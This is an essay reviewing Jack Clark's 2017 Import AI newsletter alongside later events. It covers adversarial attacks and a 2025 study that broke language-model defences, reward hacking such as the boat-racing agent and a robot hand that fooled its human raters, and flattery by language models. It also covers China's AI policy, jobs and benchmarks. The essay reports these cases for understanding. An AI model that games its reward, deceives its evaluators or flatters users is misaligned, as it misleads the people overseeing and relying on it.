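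Both defences work partly by hiding the gradient, which OpenAI says fails because an attacker can send the protected network chosen inputs, record its answers and train a substitute that imitates it. The substitute has a usable gradient, and adversarial examples that fool it often fool the original as well, because hiding the gradient does not correct the original's mistakes. Defence is also harder than attack because a defender needs good answers for every possible input, while an attacker needs only one bad input. Researchers had no theory that could rule out whole classes of attack. Every defence that OpenAI had tried blocked some attacks but was still vulnerable to an attacker who knew how it worked.

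In 2017 OpenAI suggested that stickers on a stop sign could make a car misread it. That July, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to fool an image classifier. In the 2018 version of their paper, the classifier read the stop sign as a speed limit sign in about 85% of frames filmed from a moving car, but they didn't test a complete self-driving system. Defences improved slowly. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT published a much stronger form of adversarial training on 19 June 2017, which Clark didn't cover in either of the next two issues. On a standard set of small pictures, their network got a little under half right when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. By 2024 the best networks got about 74% right, still some 20 points below their score on unaltered pictures.

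Attackers now mostly target language models, using wording that gets round a model's rules or instructions hidden in a web page. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences for language models and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, by designing each attack around the defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. OpenAI had described the same failure eight years earlier. Layers of filters make attacks harder, but as of 2026 nobody can guarantee that a model will resist them. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had spent about 1,700 hours on its newest filters and found one serious vulnerability.

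Clark was still reporting on attacks of this kind in October 2025, when he covered a team from Microsoft and other organisations that used protein-design software to produce 76,080 variants of 72 dangerous proteins. Working only on computers, the team ran the variants through the programs that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Even after the programs were patched, none caught every variant that looked likely to work.

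### Tax law and the burning boat

Adversarial examples require an attacker, but the cleaning robot on Clark's list goes wrong without one. His best explanation of why is in Issue 24, where he passed on a comparison he had heard in conversation. It likened AI researchers to the people who write tax laws, and AI systems to the international corporations that look for ways around them. Clark added that a company's legal manoeuvres serve its duty to shareholders, much as an AI system's odd behaviour serves its reward.

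In reinforcement learning, a designer wants one thing, measures something close to it, and trains an agent to maximise the measurement. Researchers call the gap between the goal and the measurement reward misspecification. Training widens it, because a more capable agent is better at finding behaviour that scores well without achieving the designer's goal. Tax law has a similar problem. A government wants revenue from profitable companies but has to define profit and where it was earned, and a corporation can obey every word of the law and still pay almost nothing. One important difference is that a tax lawyer understands what the law was meant to do, while an agent may have no representation of the designer's purpose.

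In December 2016 Clark and Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, published a post about a clear case of reward hacking. They had trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for its score, assuming that a high score meant racing well. The agent found a spot where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, crashing and catching fire as it went. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average. In Issue 31 Clark reported something similar about MIT's Super Smash Bros. Melee program, which learned to lure the game's built-in fighter into killing itself. He presented this as an ingenious tactic and mentioned "reward hacking" only in a later item in that issue, about a hedge fund.

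If a reward is hard to write down, researchers can try to learn it from people. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which appeared on 12 June 2017. A person watches two clips of an agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward predictor, gives each moment in a clip a number. If the numbers in the two clips add up to A and B, the chance that a person will prefer the first is estimated as

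eᴬ ÷ (eᴬ + eᴮ)

Totals of 2 and 1 give 73%. Software adjusts the predictor until its estimates fit the choices people have made. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips for people to compare.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. Nobody had written a reward for the backflip. On standard simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons gave results close to those of training on the true reward. Atari agents trained with 5,500 comparisons did worse than conventionally trained agents in several games but better in the racing game Enduro. People had judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The method also has a loophole. In one experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that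 it only appeared to be holding it.

OpenAI and DeepMind's paper on training agents with human feedback was arguably the most important safety paper of the half-year, but the newsletter gave it only two sentences, after the closing story in Issue 47. The issue's headline mentions that the two labs "use humans to train safe AI", which overstates what the experiments achieved. Clark wrote that the agents learn to do what they think humans will approve of, and that the method has implications for safety and needs few samples. He left out the clips, the numbers and the robot hand. Issues 45, 46 and 48 do not cover the paper.

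OpenAI later used the method on language models. In 2022 people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights, and ChatGPT followed at the end of that year. The loophole remained, because a reward based on approval will favour flattery if people approve of it. In the October 2025 issue Clark summarised a study in which Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers found that eleven language models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, even though reading them made people less willing to repair a quarrel.

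### "Appropriate Fear"

That issue opened with a speech Clark had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and sees clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said he was optimistic about how far the technology would go and about the chance of controlling it, but also "deeply afraid".

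In 2017 Clark had complained that emotion kept people from looking at the research. By 2025 he wanted people in the field to talk more about their feelings, and to spend less time explaining particular dangers and more time listening to the public's worries. He told the story of the boat again and said a language model chasing a confusing reward for being helpful was no different. That comparison is too strong, since such a reward comes partly from human judgements and a game's score doesn't, but the study of flattery shows what he meant. His newer evidence was that Anthropic's latest model, Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of recognising its own situation. He said his argument didn't depend on whether the model was really self-aware, because behaviour that its makers could neither fully explain nor predict was frightening enough. His policy request was fairly modest. He wanted the public to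 force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

The speech appeared in the newsletter on 13 October 2025. A day later David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was quoting Clark's post about the essay (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of its regulators, but Sacks's charge, which he repeated in August 2026, is that Anthropic scares the government into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow (Fortune, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants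 a DMV for AI*).

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, wrote that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril" and endorsed recent remarks by Vice President Vance. He also objected to "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies and pointed out that the company had praised several of Trump's executive orders, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reported.

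Sacks's accusation resembles Ng's hype circle, with regulation in place of research grants. Clark and Amodei published the boat example more than four years before Anthropic existed, which counts against the idea that the company made up the fear to win favourable rules. Anthropic could still benefit from the rules it supports, and the best evidence on that is what they require. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Those duties fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors and spare the startups Sacks said he was defending.

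## China, government policy and measuring AI progress

Few governments had an AI policy at the start of 2017. China published a national plan in July, and Clark had covered the build-up to it since March, mostly in items of one or two sentences.

### China, item by item

On 5 March 2017 Li Keqiang, China's premier, told parliament's annual session that the government would speed up research on new technologies and their commercial use. In Issue 33 Clark took this to mean that China had made AI "a national, strategic priority". The sentence he quoted lists AI with new materials, computer chips, drugs and 5G networks, so his headline was too strong for the evidence he gave. Still, no premier had included AI in the government's yearly report before.

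A week later, in Issue 34, he reported that Baidu employed 1,300 AI researchers and had spent billions of dollars on AI in two and a half years. In Issue 35 he reported that Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company, had built a speech recogniser using 17,000 hours of Mandarin, or nearly two years of continuous talk. The recordings came from searches that people had spoken into their phones, and included dialects, hesitations and background noise. Switchboard, the set of American phone calls on which IBM had just set a record, contains about 300 hours. Chinese companies had money, staff and users, but these figures don't show whether they were producing new ideas.

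Clark took up that question in Issue 37, when Alibaba and University College London published a method for coordinating soldiers in StarCraft. A policy network chooses each soldier's action after the soldiers exchange information through a recurrent network, which passes one summary from the first soldier to the last and another from the last to the first. Each soldier can therefore act on its own while taking account of all the others. A second network estimates how much reward their actions will bring, and training makes actions with higher estimates more likely. The soldiers learned to move without colliding, to attack and then step out of range, and to fight from cover. They fought only battles, without the economy and long-range planning that make the full game hard.

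Clark wrote that such work might help Chinese companies lose their reputation for scaling up known techniques instead of inventing new ones. That reputation was already out of date, because four researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had invented residual networks in 2015. Microsoft is an American company, but the ideas came from China, and Clark called these networks a standard tool of the field in Issue 35. In Issue 52, in July, he reported that Chinese teams had won two of the three main categories in the final ImageNet contest, one of them with a new type of network component. He added that many strong laboratories no longer bothered to enter.

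Clark was less curious about what the Chinese state did with the technology. His item in Issue 39 on the Shenzhen cameras that display jaywalkers' pictures is two sentences long, relies on the Communist Party's newspaper and offers no opinion. Yet in Issue 32, when Facebook began scanning posts for signs of suicide, he worried that the same methods could pick out people with unusual political views. In Issue 38 he introduced Hikvision as a maker of warehouse robots that sort 200,000 packages a day, and didn't mention that it was the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras. In 2019 the US government put Hikvision on a trade blacklist over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It also blacklisted SenseTime, a face recognition company whose $410 million funding round Clark covered in Issue 52. In 2018 a camera system in Ningbo wrongly accused a well-known businesswoman of jaywalking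 after it detected her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus.

In *Import AI Newsletter 40*, Clark compared China's subsidies for robot makers with the "laid back approach" of countries that left the industry to the market, and asked which system a startup would prefer. He noted the common criticism that Chinese robots were full of foreign parts, but thought this might change now that the Chinese appliance maker Midea had bought Kuka, a leading German robot company. He was right to take the policy seriously. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories in China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and Chinese suppliers outsold foreign ones there for the first time.

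### Ke Jie and the "Sputnik moment"

In Issue 38 Clark announced that AlphaGo would play Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, in China in May. In Issue 44 he reported that AlphaGo had won 3–0. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, said the program had rated many of Ke's moves in the second game as close to perfect. Few people in China could watch because the state had ordered websites to stop their live streams, for reasons Clark found unclear. He also cited a New York Times report that China was raising its spending on AI, partly because of AlphaGo, while American and European spending was flat or falling.

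Issue 45 links to a short essay by Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, on AlphaGo's limits. Karpathy pointed out that Go is unusually convenient for a computer because nothing is hidden or left to chance, a game lasts only about 200 moves, and a perfect simulator lets the program play millions of games. A robot picking objects out of a bin has none of these advantages.

In Issue 52, days after China published its AI plan, Clark wrote that "AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment". Sputnik was the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the US into spending far more on science. Clark didn't say which of AlphaGo's matches he meant, though the timing affects whether a match could have prompted the plan.

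| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | China's "Internet Plus" policy names AI as one of eleven priorities |
| 2015 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering begins a study of national AI strategy |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | China publishes a three-year plan for its AI industry |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes two reports on AI policy |
| March 2017 | Li Keqiang's speech |
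| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | China publishes its national AI plan |

Lee Sedol's defeat could have prompted Li's speech, but the Ke Jie match can't have, because it came eleven weeks after the speech. The professors advising the Chinese government who made the Sputnik comparison to the New York Times were talking about Lee's match. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that his defeat also led to high-level seminars in the Chinese military. But AI was a stated priority eight months before Lee lost, and Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) places the plan in a long line of Chinese technology policies. AlphaGo probably made the plan more urgent and more ambitious, but China would very likely have had a plan without AlphaGo.

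Clark also wrote that the US "consistently cuts its own science funding". The White House had proposed deep cuts for 2018, but Congress rejected them and raised research spending.

The plan's goal was for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models whose weights anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind. In Issue 30 Clark reported Andrew Ng's view that no laboratory was more than a year ahead of the others, and this is still a fair description of the gap between the two countries.

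### Borders and budgets

On 27 January 2017 President Trump barred citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries from entering the US. In Issue 27 Clark linked to a petition to move NIPS, the largest machine learning conference, which was due to be held in California that December. A week later he quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that foreign speakers were cancelling visits, including some from countries the ban didn't cover, and that the damage could become permanent. Clark compared this with Brexit, which had made European scientists wary of British partners in case joint work broke the rules of their EU grants.

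NIPS stayed in California. Moving it might not have helped much, since Canada refused or delayed visas for many African researchers when the conference met in Montreal in 2018. In 2025 the organisers added a second site in Mexico City, partly because American visas were hard to get.

Western governments were spending little on AI research. In Issue 31 Clark reported that Britain would invest £17 million, and joked that the Treasury had found it down the back of a sofa. Canada's funding, covered in Issue 35, was larger at C$125 million (about US$94 million), but SenseTime raised more than four times as much in a single funding round. Clark doubted that money could keep Canada in the lead while its best professors and students left for foreign companies.

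Canada spent the money on research institutes in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal. In July DeepMind chose Edmonton for its first laboratory outside Britain and let the professors it hired keep their university posts. Clark reported this in Issue 50, along with Hassabis's hope that it would help keep researchers in the city. Public money had helped to attract DeepMind, but the company closed the laboratory in 2023.

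### Robots and jobs

Early in 2017 Steven Mnuchin, the US treasury secretary, said job losses from AI were 50 to 100 years away. By Issue 44 he had backed down, saying he had been thinking of something like the Star Wars robot R2-D2.

Bill Gates took the problem more seriously. In February he argued that if a robot replaces a factory worker, the government should tax the robot roughly as it had taxed the worker, and spend the money on jobs such as teaching and caring for old people. In Issue 30 Clark wanted somebody to ask Gates whether governments should also have taxed Excel, his own company's spreadsheet program, for the jobs it had destroyed. Such a tax would be hard to apply, because nobody can draw a clear line between a robot and any other tool that saves labour. Spreadsheets also created work. NPR's Planet Money calculated in 2015 that the US had lost about 400,000 bookkeeping clerks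 since 1980 and gained about 600,000 accountants.

But a clerk who loses a job at 55 may never become an accountant, which is the best argument for Gates's tax. The economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles concluded in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that a temporary tax makes sense while workers too old to retrain are still in the labour force.

In Issue 37 Clark wrote that each new industrial robot "eliminates roughly 6.2 human workers". This was his only sentence on *Robots and Jobs* (2017), which became a standard reference. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, and estimated each area's exposure to robots from the mix of industries it had at the start. In a simplified example, if 20% of an area's workers made cars, and carmakers added 10 robots per thousand workers, the area's exposure was 2 robots per thousand.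 They relied on how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in Europe, to avoid mistaking an American industry's other troubles for the effect of robots.

Each additional robot per thousand workers went with a fall of about 0.37 percentage points in the share of people who had jobs. If 60% of people work, a thousand workers belong to a population of about 1,670, so that fall equals about 6.2 jobs per robot. This figure compares areas that had more robots with areas that had fewer, and doesn't count the people each robot replaced. It also misses jobs gained elsewhere because robots make goods cheaper and leave buyers in other areas with more to spend. The 2017 paper included lower estimates that allowed for these gains, and the version published in 2020 gave a national loss of 3.3 workers per robot. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new jobs in services made up for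 those lost in manufacturing.

Single workplaces are also a poor guide to how automation affects jobs. In Issue 33, Clark described a factory in Dongguan that had gone from 650 workers to 60 after installing 60 robot arms, or almost 10 jobs lost per arm. In Issue 30, he was puzzled that a highly automated Amazon warehouse employed about a thousand people while a Walmart warehouse of similar size employed 350. The Amazon warehouse may have handled far more orders. In Issue 49, Clark guessed that McDonald's would keep adding staff as it installed ordering kiosks, but that the kiosks might hold down their wages.

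### War, inequality or stagnation

Clark collected several gloomy forecasts in Issue 48. Jack Ma, Alibaba's chairman, had already predicted "much more pain than happiness" over the next 30 years. He now said that the first two technological revolutions had caused the two world wars and that a third revolution was under way, but he didn't explain how the earlier ones had led to war. Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google in China, expected AI to wipe out jobs without creating new kinds of work to replace them, and to shift the balance of power between countries. Only Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, offered policies: health insurance that doesn't depend on having a job, direct government employment, and larger tax credits for people on low pay.

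Clark's argument was more careful than Ma's or Lee's. Farming and manufacturing had automated in the twentieth century with limited harm because other, growing industries could take in the displaced workers. He worried about what would happen if some industries adopted AI quickly and the rest barely grew. Suppose two industries employ 50 people each. One doubles its output per worker, but its customers want only 20% more of what it makes, so it now needs 30 people. The other 20 must find work in the industry that hasn't improved. Most people would then work where productivity and pay were stagnant, while a small group in the automated industry did well. The economist William Baumol had described a similar process in 1967, though he expected wages in the slower industry to rise as it competed for staff. Clark feared the gap would widen. His example was towns whose shops were closing because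 of online retail, while Amazon's good jobs were hundreds of miles away.

He proposed no remedy. Some later figures fit his worry. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, and the International Business Times reported that 2026 was on course to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. But the share had been falling for decades, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

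### Voice cloning and secret weapons

Lyrebird, a startup from the University of Montreal, announced in April 2017 that it could imitate a person's voice from a minute of recorded speech. Its samples included Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. In Issue 40 Clark imagined combining the voices with generated video to turn any politician into a "meat puppet", and wrote that propaganda would never be the same. Three weeks later Oxford researchers animated a single photograph so that the face appeared to speak recorded words. In Issue 43 Clark concluded that ordinary people would be targets as well as celebrities, because the method needed so little data.

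He did not suggest a rule for either technology. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The next month, the US communications regulator ruled that calls using artificial voices were illegal without the recipient's consent.

Clark wrote Issue 42 after a computer virus spread around the world using a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. He expected governments to hoard attacks on AI systems in the same way. He suggested that AI companies might eventually need common standards to prevent this, like the "Digital Geneva Convention" Microsoft was promoting for computer security. An agreement among companies can't stop governments from finding flaws themselves, but it could commit the companies to fixing the ones they know about.

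### Datasets as a leading indicator

All these arguments depend on how fast AI is improving, and Clark wanted better ways to measure it. In Issue 32, two weeks after asking readers whether new datasets were a leading indicator of progress, he said they were. His evidence was ImageNet, which appeared in 2009, three years before deep learning's breakthrough on it. His new examples were MoleculeNet, for predicting the properties of molecules, and HolStep, for mathematical proofs.

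HolStep is a dataset of about two million proof steps from more than 11,000 computer-checked proofs. Neural networks were trained on it to classify whether a step was useful in proving a given theorem. Half the steps were useful, so random guessing would be 50% accurate, and the best networks reached 83%. Including the theorem in the input didn't improve their accuracy, which means they had learned what useful steps tend to look like and weren't following the argument.

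Nine years later, AI is solving famous math problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported. By July, the model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and Terence Tao noted that anyone could check the counterexample quickly.

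Clark was right that AI would become able to do mathematics, but HolStep did not indicate when this would happen and was not what brought it about. The general models that now do mathematics learned mostly from ordinary text and from practice on problems with checkable answers. Testing his rule also requires counting failures. In Issue 28, Clark had described CommAI, Facebook's set of tasks for teaching machines through language, which led to nothing comparable.

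Benchmark designers now often choose problems because AI can't solve them. Epoch AI released the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. A new benchmark may still be a sign that AI will soon solve a problem, even when the designers chose that problem because it was too hard for AI.

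### After ImageNet

The ImageNet contest ended in 2017, and in Issue 35 Clark was sorry to lose "a simple, handy measure for AI progress". Its usual score was the top-five error, the share of photographs for which the correct label isn't among a program's five best guesses. This fell from about 15% in 2012 to 2.25% in the final contest. Clark thought researchers had begun to overfit, tuning their programs to the peculiarities of one set of pictures. Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this in 2019 by collecting new photographs in the same way. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the programs that did best on the old ones also did best on the new ones. Recht's team concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that overfitting was not the main cause of the drop.

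In Issue 43 Clark suggested WebVision, a set of 2.4 million uncurated images from the web, as a possible successor to ImageNet. Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, told him there might be no single successor, because researchers were moving on to several different problems. She was right, and WebVision never became a common benchmark.

Another way to measure progress is to ask experts what they expect. Issue 45 covers a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 machine learning researchers, who gave even odds that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Asian respondents expected this to happen much sooner than North Americans did. Overall, respondents estimated that AI would beat people at StarCraft in 2022, write a decent school essay in 2026 and automate AI research in 2100. "How convenient!" Clark wrote about the last estimate. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat 99.8% of ranked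 StarCraft players in 2019, and ChatGPT could write a decent school essay in 2022. When Grace's team repeated the survey in 2023, the even-odds date had moved from about 2061 to 2047.

### From the AI Index to government monitoring

Clark also helped to run the AI Index, a Stanford project to track AI progress in "a factual, objective fashion". He announced it in Issue 34, where he advertised for a manager, and repeated the advertisement in Issue 37. The five people in charge included Clark, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Raymond Perrault. The first report came out that November, and Stanford has published a new edition almost every year since. According to the 2025 edition, American institutions produced 40 notable new models in the previous year and Chinese ones produced 15. On one common test of knowledge, the best American model's lead over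 the best Chinese one had shrunk from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Both scores were close to the test's ceiling by then, so the true gap may have been larger.

The index relies heavily on what companies choose to publish. In Issue 51 Clark reported Elon Musk's suggestion that governments track AI's abilities so they would be better prepared if they had to regulate it. Clark later made the case in detail with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that governments that can't measure AI must rely on companies for information and tend to act only after something has gone wrong. They wanted public bodies to test systems already in use, look for bias in datasets and follow progress on research benchmarks, starting with small pilot projects.

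Clark had co-founded Anthropic by then, so he was asking governments to examine his own company as well as its rivals. In 2023 Britain set up a public institute to test advanced models, and the US soon followed. In September 2025 the American body reported that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security. That body is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, so its comparisons of American and foreign models need independent checks.
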